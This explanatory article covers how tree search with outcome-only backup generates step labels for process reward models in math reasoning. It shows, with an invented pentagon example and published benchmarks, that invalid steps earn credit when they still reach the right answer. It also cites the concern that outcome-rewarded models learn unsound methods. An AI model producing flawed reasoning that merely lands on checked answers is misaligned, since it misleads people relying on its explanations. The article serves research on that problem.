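# Outcome-only backup in tree search for reasoning data: how flawed steps earn credit from correct answers

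## Steps, final answers, and two meanings of a good step

Large language models usually solve a math problem by writing out a solution one line or paragraph at a time, ending with an answer. Developers improve them by training on examples of good and bad reasoning, so they need to know which parts of a solution are good. People can mark the steps, but this is slow and expensive. Tree search is cheaper because it needs no human marking of steps. A program takes a partial solution, has a model finish it many times, checks only the final answers, and credits the earlier steps according to how often those answers are right. However, a step that often leads to the right answer can still be wrong.

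### How a model writes a solution

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain why it helps to write out intermediate work. A single pass through the network does a limited amount of computation, but a model that writes down a partial result can build on it in the next pass, for as many rounds as the problem needs. Early mistakes matter because the model builds on its earlier lines whether or not they are true.

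Researchers split a written solution into steps, often at line breaks. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, point out that the splits then depend heavily on the format of the model's training data, so steps can differ a good deal in size. Here a step is one unit of a written solution, usually a sentence or a paragraph. A prefix is the problem together with the steps written so far. The policy is the language model that proposes the next step. The term comes from reinforcement learning, and Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use it in the same sense in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Because the policy picks its tokens partly at random, two runs from the same prefix can end differently. A rollout is one run from a prefix to a final answer.

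### Why answers are cheap to check and steps are not

In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, every answer is a whole number, so Uesato and colleagues could grade solutions by comparing answers as text. Other problem sets need a symbolic checker, a program that recognises 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. Both methods take almost no compute, so a developer can grade as many rollouts as they can sample.

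Steps have no answer key, because a valid step can take many forms and its validity depends on what came before it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic arithmetic problems with steps that a simple parser could verify, such as "15 + 7 = 22". But even for the grade-school problems in GSM8K, they had to use a stronger language model as a judge and then review a substantial part of its verdicts by hand.

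Competition mathematics is much more expensive. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, report more than 500 hours of human work to mark 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions, which comes to about a quarter of an hour per step. Many of their problems ask for a proof, so there is no short answer to compare and every step needs checking. (Proofs in a formal language such as Lean are an exception, because a proof checker can verify each line. The solutions at issue here are in ordinary prose.)

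### Outcome supervision and process supervision

Outcome supervision is a training signal based only on the final answer, while process supervision is based on the individual steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) paid people to label steps by hand for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which gives the main reason for wanting such labels. On a hard problem, most of a model's solutions contain an error somewhere, so marking the whole solution wrong provides little information. A step label locates the error directly, so the learner doesn't have to work out where the solution went wrong, a difficulty that reinforcement-learning researchers call credit assignment.

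Rewarding only results also raises a safety concern, because a model may learn to reach them by methods that nobody would endorse. Uesato and colleagues give the example of education, where the student needs the explanation. A program can easily filter out explanations that end in a wrong answer, but it is much harder to filter out bad explanations that end in a right one.

Their experiment on GSM8K gives some support to this worry. A model trained only on whether its answers were right and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions had nearly equal final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%. But when human raters read the solutions with right answers, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. The raters often disagreed, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The first figure ranges from 7.9% to 31.7%, and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%,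 depending on whether both raters or only one had to object.

Developers often use step labels to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. They can use the scores to choose the best of many finished solutions, to reward a policy during reinforcement learning, or to steer a search. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest one. An outcome reward model learns only from final answers.

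A process reward model scores each step, but what a high score means depends on the labels in its training data. Researchers have used at least two quite different kinds of labels.

### A pentagon and three opening steps

An invented example, which will recur as an illustration, makes the difference easier to see. How many diagonals has a convex pentagon? A diagonal joins two corners that are not neighbours, and the answer is 5. Suppose that a policy, on different runs, opens its solution with one of these steps:

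| | Opening step | Valid? | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each of the five vertices is an end of two diagonals. | Yes | 5 × 2 = 10, and half of that is 5, since every diagonal has two ends. In some rollouts the model forgets to halve and answers 10. |
| B | A polygon has as many diagonals as sides. | No. This is true only of the pentagon; a hexagon has 9 diagonals. | Five sides, so the answer is 5. |
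| C | Each vertex is an end of three diagonals. | No | 5 × 3 = 15, and 15 divided by 2 is not whole. In some rollouts the model notices this, recounts and answers 5. |

The validity of a step is whether it is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, whoever continues from it. The value of a step is the chance that a given model reaches the right answer after it. For a model π, a prefix p and a step s, the value is

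V(π, p, s) = P(the final answer is right, given that π continues from p followed by s).

Unlike a step's value, its validity does not depend on the policy π. In the illustration, step B may well have the highest value of the three, because almost any model that accepts it will answer 5. Step A is the only valid one, but some rollouts from it fail because the model forgets to halve. With a model that makes this mistake less often, A's value would rise towards 1, even though the prefix and the step are the same. Step C also has some value, because the model corrects it in some rollouts.

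B's high value also depends on the problem being about a pentagon. A polygon with n sides has n(n − 3)/2 diagonals, which equals n only when n is 5. In a hexagon problem, the same sentence would lead to the answer 6 instead of 9, and its value would fall sharply. The sentence is false in both problems, but checking the final answer can't reveal the error in the pentagon problem.

Lee and Hockenmaier draw the same distinction in their survey of evaluation methods, where value is one reading of what they call utility. They conclude that neither validity nor utility guarantees the other. For example, the step "The angles of a pentagon add up to 540 degrees" is valid but useless for counting the pentagon's diagonals. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) calls such steps redundant and scores redundancy separately from validity. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers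 a "neutral" option that covered similar cases.

Wang and colleagues deliberately chose value. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and they estimate it with a second model, the completer, which finishes the solution several times from that step. They argue that reasoning exists to reach a well-founded result, so a step that can lead to one is a good step. They accept that this definition adds some noise. I think the weakness of any such scheme is that the automatic check establishes only that the result is correct, even when, as with step B, the result has no foundation.

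Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, object to the mixture more directly. They argue that a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, regardless of what happens later, while a value model predicts what will happen later. Developers who train a PRM on the results of rollouts are therefore in effect training a value model.

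It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Uesato and colleagues expect the two measures to agree better in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the final answer wrong. One of their results supports this. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, and its step predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, while the final-answer labels it was trained on matched them 77% of the time. But they tested it on grade-school arithmetic, where there are few ways to reach the right answer after a wrong step, and they caution against generalising from the result. To test whether the measures agree on harder problems, researchers need solutions in which people have marked the wrong steps.

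### Marking only the first error

Steps that follow a mistake are hard to mark. After step C the model may write "5 × 3 = 15". The arithmetic is right but the 3 is wrong, so two careful markers could reasonably disagree about whether the line is an error. For this reason Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, ask only for the earliest wrong step. Each solution's label is then the position of that step, or −1 if every step is correct. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, use the same convention for problems in science and logic.

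Lightman and colleagues also stopped at the first error, but they did so to compare the two kinds of supervision fairly and to keep labelling costs low. With this rule, both kinds give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one, step labels add only the location of the first error.

The convention doesn't specify how to label the later steps. Uesato and colleagues count everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) follows the same rule when it evaluates a PRM, but acknowledges that the rule may not match how reasoning actually works. In the pentagon example, a rollout that recovers from step C includes the line that each vertex is an end of two diagonals. The rule labels this line incorrect, even though it is true and the solution needs it.

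Zhang and colleagues avoid the question by deleting the later steps from their training data. Pandit and colleagues mark every step and are deliberately strict, as competition judges are. They count a step as incorrect if it contains a mistake or relies on an earlier mistake. Under this rule, "5 × 3 = 15" is incorrect, but the recount is not if the rule is read literally.

Even the definition of a mistake can depend on value as well as validity. Uesato and colleagues told their labellers to count a step as a major mistake if its content was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the correct solution any more without undoing it. The second condition concerns value because it depends on whether the solution can still be completed correctly from that step.

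### ProcessBench and its score

ProcessBench is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Zheng and colleagues took 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which are harder and range from competition to olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The models divided their text into steps very unevenly, so the researchers had another language model redraw the boundaries and discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

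The markers had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an entrance test. They still hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people marked each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three markers agreed, and about 30% of the material was lost during marking.

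That left 2,221 flawed solutions and 1,179 sound ones. Only 1,700 of the solutions have a wrong final answer, so several hundred must be flawed winning paths, which are solutions that reach the right answer but contain at least one invalid step.

The labels are more reliable for some problems than for others. The first three markers agreed on 95.9% of sound GSM8K solutions but 47.8% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. For hard problems, then, the position of the first error is partly a matter of judgement, even for experts with the reference solution. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong and that the discarded solutions may have belonged to the most difficult problems.

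To take the test, a model reads a problem and a solution and gives the position of the first error, or reports that there is none. A PRM produces scores instead, so the tester picks a threshold and takes the first step that falls below it; *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), one of the recent papers that still use ProcessBench, sets the threshold at 0.5. On a flawed solution only the exact position counts as a correct response. If a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b the accuracy on sound ones, the score is their harmonic mean:

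F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

(Elsewhere in machine learning, F1 usually combines precision and recall, so the two are not interchangeable.)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model can't get a high F1 by doing well on only sound or only flawed solutions. On the GSM8K part, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct rarely reported errors, so it was right about 100% of the sound solutions but only 7.7% of the flawed ones. An ordinary average would give it about 54, but its F1 is 14.3. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, with 40.6% on flawed solutions and 4.7% on sound ones, for an F1 of 8.4. In their own tests, Sun and colleagues found that general language models more often reported errors that were not there, while PRMs more often missed real ones.

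A verifier that scores well on ProcessBench can still do poorly on other kinds of solutions. Most ProcessBench problems have a single short answer, and the models that wrote its solutions were much weaker than the best models of 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading open PRM, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 when Pandit and colleagues set the same first-error task on olympiad-level solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The weaker verifiers in their study failed mostly by marking nearly every step as correct.

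## Running the search and passing wins up the tree

Human marking, as used for ProcessBench, is too slow for hundreds of thousands of problems, so developers usually use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method from game-playing programs. MCTS runs more rollouts from the branches that have done well so far.

In the tree for a math problem, the root is the problem itself, each node is a prefix and each edge is a step. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, note that transitions between nodes are deterministic, because adding a given step to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. The only randomness is in which steps the model writes.

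### The four phases

The program repeats one cycle many times, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides the cycle into four phases. In the first, selection, the program starts at the root and chooses one child at each node until it reaches a leaf, a node without children. In the second, expansion, the policy writes several candidate next steps from that leaf, and each becomes a new child. A language model can write any number of different steps, so the tree holds only a small sample of them.

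The third phase is the rollout. The completer finishes the solution from a new node, and a checker compares the final answer with the known one. The fourth is backup, in which the program goes back up the path and updates two numbers for each step, its visit count and a score for how those visits ended. Every step on the path receives the same result, whether it helped, made no difference or was false.

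Selection is the delicate phase. A program that always took the child with the best average so far could abandon a good step after one unlucky rollout, while one that chose at random would spend most of its rollouts on hopeless steps. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each node as a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), adds a bonus to the average of each child that the search has rarely visited. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, a system that trains small models on solutions from tree search, write it as

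UCT(s) = Q(s) + c √(ln N_parent / N(s)).

Here Q(s) is the average result after step s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, N_parent is the number of visits to the node above it, and c is a constant that scales the bonus. The bonus shrinks with each visit to s and grows slowly as the program visits other steps under the same parent. The bonus is infinite for a step with no visits, so the program tries that step first.

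A common variant, PUCT, also uses the policy's probability for the step. *AlphaMath Almost Zero* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) sets the bonus to c · P(s) · √N_parent / (1 + N(s)), where P(s) is an average of the model's probabilities for the step's tokens. The search therefore starts with the steps the model is most likely to write, and the model can give a false step as high a probability as a true one.

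### Two backup rules

rStar-Math keeps a running sum. In its first two rounds of data generation, a finished solution counts +1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the program adds that number to the sum q of every step on the path:

q(s) after this rollout = q(s) before it + (1 or −1).

The Q(s) in the selection formula is q(s) divided by the number of visits. A step that leads to right and wrong answers equally often has a Q of 0.

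AlphaMath stores the average directly and does without rollouts. When the search reaches a finished solution, the result is again +1 or −1. When it reaches an unfinished one, a value model supplies a prediction between −1 and 1, and the program backs that up instead. The value model is the policy itself with one extra output layer. After each visit,

Q(s) = (sum of all results and predictions backed up through s) / N(s).

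A node's average is thus the average of its children's values, weighted by each child's visit count, if we ignore visits that ended at the node itself.

| | rStar-Math | AlphaMath |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a finished solution | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Value of an unfinished one | None at first; from round 3, a learned starting value | The value model's prediction |
| Selection rule | UCT, c = 2 | PUCT, c = 1.25 |
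| Candidates per step | 8 | 5 |
| Maximum depth | 16 steps | 8 steps |
| Search per problem | 16 rollouts | 40 simulations in each of 10 trees |

The two rules give the same number if every visit ends in a finished solution, but they differ when some visits stop at unfinished nodes. At the start of the first round, the value model's predictions are close to 0 because its extra layer is still untrained, and these predictions pull the averages towards 0. In the pentagon illustration, suppose that of 20 visits to step B ("A polygon has as many diagonals as sides"), 14 end in the right answer, 1 ends in a wrong one and 5 stop at unfinished nodes with a value of 0. B's average is then (14 − 1)/20, or 0.65.

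After the round, Chen and colleagues train the value model on the averages from the tree. In the next round, the model may assign a high value to a prefix containing B before the search has reached any answer from it. The final answers are still the only outside evidence, but the credit B received from them in one round now influences the search in the next. rStar-Math has a similar loop from its third round on, when a reward model trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring steps supplies each step's starting value.

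Some systems replace the average with a maximum, so that a node takes the value of its best child. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for code, where running the program gives a clear pass or fail, and the average for mathematics, where results vary more. With a maximum, one lucky rollout gives every step above it full credit.

### The pentagon tree after 40 visits

The invented pentagon problem shows how selection uses these numbers. Suppose the tree has two opening steps so far, A ("Each of the five vertices is an end of two diagonals") and B, and the program has visited each 20 times to get a fair comparison. After A, the model answers 5 in 12 rollouts and fails to halve in the other 8. After B, it answers 5 in 19 rollouts and gets the other wrong. With c = 1.4, each step has a bonus of 1.4 × √(ln 40 / 20), or about 0.60.

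| Step | Valid? | Wins | Losses | Sum q | Average Q | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| B | No | 19 | 1 | 18 | 0.9 | 1.50 |

The next visit goes to B, the invalid step. If B's average stays at 0.9, B receives about 900 more visits before A's bonus grows enough for A to receive its 21st. The constant 1.4 is close to √2, the value that *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) gives in the standard bandit formula. With rStar-Math's c = 2, B receives about 170 more visits first, which is still ten times the system's usual budget for a whole problem.

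The formula is working as intended, since the search's only information about either step is how its rollouts ended. The backup also counts a mistake that the model makes two lines later against A. By the end, the tree contains many solutions that begin with B and few that begin with A, so training examples drawn from it will mostly come from B's branch.

### What the average converges to

Without selection, a program runs many rollouts from the same prefix with the same completer. The results are independent draws, so their average approaches 2V − 1, where V is the value of the step for that completer. If the true values are those in the table, the average approaches 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. After 20 rollouts the typical error is about 0.22 for A and 0.10 for B, and it halves each time the number of rollouts quadruples. More rollouts therefore give a better estimate of value, but B's average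 stays near 0.9 no matter how many the developer runs.

With UCT, the average converges to a different value because the program chooses among the continuations as well as the opening steps. Step C of the illustration is "Each vertex is an end of three diagonals". If the model recounts and answers 5 in one rollout in five, and otherwise gives a wrong answer, plain rollouts give C a value of −0.6.

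Suppose the search builds a tree below C with two children, one that recounts and always ends in 5, and one that continues without recounting and always fails. The program tries each once and then follows the formula. Of the first 20 visits to C, 19 go to the recount and 1 to the failing step, so C's average is (19 − 1)/20 = 0.9, the same as B's. After 100 visits it is 0.96. If C has seven failing children instead of one, the average rises more slowly but still reaches 0.3 after 20 visits and 0.72 after 100. Step C and the model have not changed, but the average now mostly reflects the continuations that the search visits most, which the model would seldom write on its own.

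Kocsis and Szepesvári call this movement drift, and they show that the average at a node tends to the value of its best child, because the share of visits to worse children shrinks towards zero. Their main theorem assumes that every run ends within a fixed number of steps D, each state offers a fixed number of actions K, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies the exploration bonus by D. Under these conditions, after n runs, the gap between the expected average at the root and the best achievable value is at most of order (log n)/n. The probability of choosing a worse action at the root also falls to zero at a polynomial rate.

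A text search can meet most of these conditions. It has a depth limit, it samples a fixed number of candidates at each node, and a developer can rescale results from −1 and +1 to 0 and 1. The factor D allows for rewards at every step, whereas outcome-only backup has a single reward at the end. But the theorem applies only to the steps in the tree. If a policy would recount one time in five, a set of five candidates has about a 67% chance of including a recount, and a set of eight has about an 83% chance. A wider tree is therefore more likely to contain a way to rescue C.

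Shah, Xie and Xu (2022), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found that the proof wrongly assumes a kind of independence between results, when each choice in the tree depends on earlier results below it. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) accepts the criticism. Shah and colleagues prove convergence for a different bonus, which grows with the fourth root of the parent's visit count instead of the square root of its logarithm. Their result covers deterministic transitions, such as those in text, and *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends the analysis to random ones.

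The repaired theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic formula in rStar-Math. AlphaMath's bonus is closer to the one the theorem covers, and has the same form as AlphaGo Zero's, which Shah and colleagues cite as a practical success of this kind of formula. They also allow for errors in the leaf values, and find that part of such an error remains at the root however long the search runs. Their setting discounts later rewards and these math systems don't, so the result suggests but doesn't prove that errors from a learned value model would persist in the same way.

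Outcome-only backup scores every finished solution +1 or −1, so a step's best achievable value is +1 if the tree contains any path from it to the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. In the pentagon tree, all three opening steps have such a path, so all three averages tend to +1. Picking B is therefore not a failure under the theorem, because B ties for best.

### How the search budget changes the credit

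Real searches stop far short of this limit. With 16 rollouts and eight candidates for the first step, the first eight rollouts each visit a different child if all the candidates survive, leaving eight for everything else. Most steps further down get only one or two visits, so their averages are mostly luck. Guan and colleagues warn that a search with too little exploration can overrate poor steps for this reason. In the illustration, a single visit to C has a one-in-five chance of giving it a perfect score.

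They also report better results with more rollouts per problem. The reward model from their first round, which used 8, was unreliable. The second round used 16, and its reward model raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 75.2% to 84.1% when they tested both with the same policy. But the second round also used a different model to write the solutions, so the extra rollouts may explain only part of the gain.

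A larger budget therefore has two effects on a step like C. It makes accidental credit less likely, because one lucky rollout counts for less among many. It also gives the search more time to find the repair and return to it, which raises C's average for a reason other than luck. Plain rollouts have only the first effect. With UCT, the second eventually outweighs the first if C keeps receiving visits, though this can take a long time when C starts with a low score and its siblings start with high ones. Neither effect helps with B, which scores well from the start.

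Developers also tend to run the most rollouts on the problems where right answers are rarest. In its last round, rStar-Math ran 64 more rollouts, and up to 128 if needed, on problems still unsolved after 16, and it grew several trees from different random seeds. The share of olympiad-level problems with at least one right answer rose from 62.16% to 80.58%. Some of the new solutions are surely sound, since the models had also improved. But the procedure keeps sampling until an answer matches, and a flawed solution can match too. If a policy has a 1% chance per rollout of reaching the right answer by bad reasoning, and the rollouts are independent, the chance of at least one such solution is 15% in 16 rollouts and 72% in 128.

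Wrong answer keys make this worse. Guan and colleagues looked at 20 of the problems still unsolved at the end and found that 19 had an incorrect reference answer. For those 19, failing to match the reference was the right result. But when the key is wrong, only wrong solutions can earn +1, and each extra rollout is another chance to produce one.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether a larger budget removes flawed winning paths. They ran several sampling and search methods, including MCTS, with increasing numbers of solutions, and people read the solutions with right answers. Accuracy rose with the budget under both automatic and human checking, but the gap between the two remained. The tree searches used 100 problems from MATH, with a process reward model as the guide instead of the answer key.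 The experiment is good evidence that more search doesn't eliminate these flawed paths, but it doesn't show that their share grows with the budget.

Another of their comparisons is closer to data generation. On problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, they counted a problem as solved if any sampled solution had the right answer. The share of flawed solutions among these successes was substantially higher than when a reward model picked one solution per problem. A developer who uses the answer key to select paths from a tree also accepts any path whose final answer matches.

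Compute also limits the search budget. Generating the data for rStar-Math took about three days per round on 60 A100 GPUs in the middle rounds, and a week in the last. The averages in published datasets therefore have both problems, since many come from only a few rollouts and the search selected which rollouts to run.

### Why the same backup is sound in Go

Guan and colleagues explain their rule by comparing it to how Go players judge their moves by the game's outcome and improve those judgements over many games. The comparison holds for how the backup works, but a win means something different in Go than in reasoning problems.

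In Go, a move matters only for its effect on the result. If an ugly move wins against every reply, it is a good move, and a high average for it is correct. The rules also keep illegal moves out of the tree, so the search only has to evaluate whether a move wins. A text search has no rules to exclude invalid steps, so if the policy writes step B, the program adds it to the tree like any other step.

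Go also has an opponent, and searching the opponent's replies can correct an overrated move. The Chessprogramming wiki's *UCT* describes a weakness of random playouts: a losing move can look strong if only one or two replies refute it, because random play seldom finds them. UCT corrects this over time by reversing the sign of the values at the opponent's nodes. Visits then concentrate on the replies that hurt the first player most, and the losing move's average falls. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested this on artificial two-player games, averaging over 200 game trees with 200 runs each. Plain sampling's error rate levelled off well above zero, while UCT's kept falling towards zero.

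A written solution has no opponent. Below step C, the search looks for continuations that reach the correct answer even if C is wrong, and it doesn't look for objections to C. The same formula that lowers a bad move's value in Go, where the opponent's replies expose its weakness, can therefore raise a bad step's value here. For example, the tree has no node for an opponent's objection to step B, such as "What about a hexagon?"

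The answer 5 was known before the search began. A developer who trains on the solutions wants a model that can also count the diagonals of other polygons, and that requires correct reasoning. A matching answer is a sign of correct reasoning, and Chen and colleagues rely on it when they write that a correct answer typically suggests an accurate solution. Guan and colleagues are less confident, at least about small models, whose intermediate steps they describe as often flawed even when the answer is right. They have the policy write Python code with each step, and they drop steps whose code fails to run.

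Chen and colleagues give an example from their own search in which failed steps earn positive credit. The problem asks for the sum of all positive integers ν for which the least common multiple of ν and 20 is 60. In the first step, the model argues that the sum is 3, and its code crashes. It rewrites the code several times, but every version crashes. In the last step, it gives the correct answer, 126, without any calculation. Chen and colleagues discard such solutions after the search, but within the tree the path counts as a win, so the backup adds +1 to each failed step.

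## Turning win counts into step labels

After K rollouts per step, a number the developer chooses, every step has a count of how many continuations ended in the right answer. The developer then has to turn this count into a training target for the PRM. The target can be the fraction of continuations that succeeded, a yes-or-no label based on a minimum number of successes, or a comparison that records only which of two steps did better. All of these targets start from the same count, so none can separate a valid step from an invalid one that succeeds equally often. But they make different mistakes, and some make many more than others.

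### Hard and soft labels

Wang and colleagues defined the two usual labels in *Math-Shepherd*. For a step with K rollouts,

soft label = (number of rollouts that reach the right answer) / K

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a step's hard label as the maximum of its K rollout results, each 0 or 1. A single lucky rollout is therefore enough to give the step full credit, as it is when a search backs up the maximum.

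Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) defend the hard label on logical grounds in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. They argue that, false positives aside, one success is enough to show that a prefix is correct. A failure is weaker evidence, because the completer may have made a mistake later. The *Math-Shepherd* team also had a practical reason for using hard labels, which let them use ordinary language-model training with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

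The soft label keeps more of the information in the count. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, show that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the soft label equals the step's value V on average, with a variance of V(1 − V)/K. For a step with a value of 0.5 and eight rollouts, the typical error is about 0.18, so the same step could easily be labeled 3/8 or 5/8. They also prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same rollouts has a smaller variance. To reduce the variance without more sampling, they mix in the rollouts from the following step, which in a simulation helped about as much as 25% more rollouts.

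Some developers train on soft labels directly. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) does this with a training set of about 200,000 solutions. One argument for this is that an uncertain label, near 0.5, has less influence on the model. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each label pushes the model's raw score in proportion to the label minus the current prediction. In the invented pentagon problem, the success rates were 0.6 for step A (two diagonals at each vertex), 0.95 for step B (as many diagonals as sides) and 0.2 for step C (three diagonals at each vertex). If the model starts at 0.5 for all three, the pushes are +0.1 for A, +0.45 for B and −0.3 for C, so the strongest push raises the score of B, even though B is false.

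### Two formulas for the errors of a hard label

Suppose that an invalid step still leads to the right answer in a fraction r of rollouts. Call r the repair rate, although repair is only one of the ways an invalid step can succeed. One rollout fails with probability 1 − r, and K independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − r)^K. The hard label is positive in every other case, so

P(false-positive label) = 1 − (1 − r)^K.

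A valid step gets a false-negative label only if every rollout from it fails. If its success rate is p,

P(false-negative label) = (1 − p)^K.

| Rollouts K | False positive, r = 0.2 | False negative, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

Step C of the illustration has a repair rate of 0.2, so with eight rollouts it gets a positive label 83% of the time. A valid step on a hard problem, with a success rate of 0.1, gets one only 57% of the time. Increasing the number of rollouts, K, makes a positive label more likely for both steps, which improves labeling of the valid step but worsens it for C, so no K is right for both. As K grows, every step with any chance of success eventually gets a positive label.

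The choice of K hardly matters for B, which gets a positive label 95% of the time with a single rollout and almost always with more.

### Comparing the labels with human marks

*Math-Shepherd* tested its labels on 160 hand-marked steps from GSM8K's training problems, using LLaMA2-70B fine-tuned on math problems as the completer. With four rollouts, the hard labels agreed with the human marks on 86% of the steps. Accuracy fell with more rollouts, and the paper suggests that false positives may be the cause. The formulas predict this pattern when most valid steps are easy to finish. Four rollouts are then enough to find a success for nearly all of them, and further rollouts mostly give the invalid steps more chances. But with a sample of 160 steps, the 86% figure has a margin of about five points either way, so four may not be the true optimum.

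The soft labels, by contrast, moved closer to the human marks as K grew, at least when measured by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The team nevertheless trained on hard labels with eight rollouts, because verifiers trained on either kind performed about equally well. They write in their limitations that annotation quality rises with the number of rollouts, but their results support this only for soft labels.

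Rollouts did label steps more accurately than a method that needs less compute. Hard labels from a 13-billion-parameter completer were right on 85% of the steps, compared with 75% for a rule that checks whether a step's numbers match those in a reference solution. Larger completers gave better labels, and labels were markedly worse when the completer had not trained on the questions in the test. The team conclude that completers should learn the questions in advance. This could introduce labeling errors, because a completer that already knows the answer may also reach it from an invalid step.

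Hard labels seem to do much worse on competition problems than on GSM8K, which is easy. Xie and colleagues compared them with the human step labels in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected on the MATH benchmark. With seven completers from the Qwen family, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the hard labels were right on only 61.0% to 66.5% of the steps. The largest completer scored 63.1% and the smallest 65.5%, so the advantage of larger completers did not carry over. One explanation is that a stronger model reaches the correct answer from more valid steps but also repairs more invalid ones.

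Researchers disagree about which label trains a better PRM. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified steps with 70.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. They describe their test set only as small and built from MATH problems, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap reflects step validity. Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, found no difference on ProcessBench, where PRMs trained on either label scored an F1 of 40.2. Hard labels did better only after the team filtered the data. They object that soft labels score many correct steps below 1, which makes correct steps harder to distinguish from incorrect ones. They also consider eight rollouts too few to estimate the fraction of wins well.

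### Raising the threshold

A developer who worries about steps like C can require more than one success. The effect on the pentagon illustration follows from the binomial distribution. With eight rollouts per step, the chances of a positive label are:

| Successes required | A (valid) | B (invalid) | C (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 8 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.83 |
| At least 3 | 0.95 | over 0.99 | 0.20 |
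| At least 5 | 0.59 | over 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All 8 | 0.02 | 0.66 | under 0.01 |

Requiring three successes removes most of C's false positives and makes A only slightly more likely to be rejected. Requiring five removes nearly all of them, but A then gets a negative label about 40% of the time. No threshold removes B while keeping A, because B succeeds more often and so is more likely to pass at any threshold. Under the strictest rule, B still passes in two cases out of three, while A, the only valid step, almost always fails.

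Zhang and colleagues tested thresholds on 3 million training examples with eight rollouts per step. At a threshold of 0, a step is labeled positive if any rollout succeeds, and at 7/8 all eight must succeed. They trained a PRM at each threshold and tested it on ProcessBench. They also had each PRM choose the best of eight solutions to each problem in a set, and counted how often the chosen answer was right.

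| Threshold | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2 | 65.5 |
| 1/8 | 40.2 | 65.3 |
| 2/8 | 39.0 | 65.0 |
| 3/8 | 37.9 | 64.8 |
| 4/8 | 36.6 | 64.9 |
| 5/8 | 35.6 | 64.5 |
| 6/8 | 33.6 | 64.6 |
| 7/8 | 29.5 | 64.4 |

Stricter thresholds made the PRM worse at finding errors, and the team recommend labeling a step positive if any rollout succeeds. Strict thresholds probably hurt because they turn many valid steps into negatives, and these errors add up over a solution. If a solution has five valid steps, each with a value of 0.9, and all eight rollouts must succeed, each step passes with probability 0.43 and all five pass only 1.5% of the time. With the ordinary hard label, they practically always pass. Strict labels therefore train the PRM on many sound solutions that are marked as containing an error. Because Zhang and colleagues delete the steps after a negative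 one, an early false negative probably also removes valid later steps. Steps like B, meanwhile, keep their positive labels.

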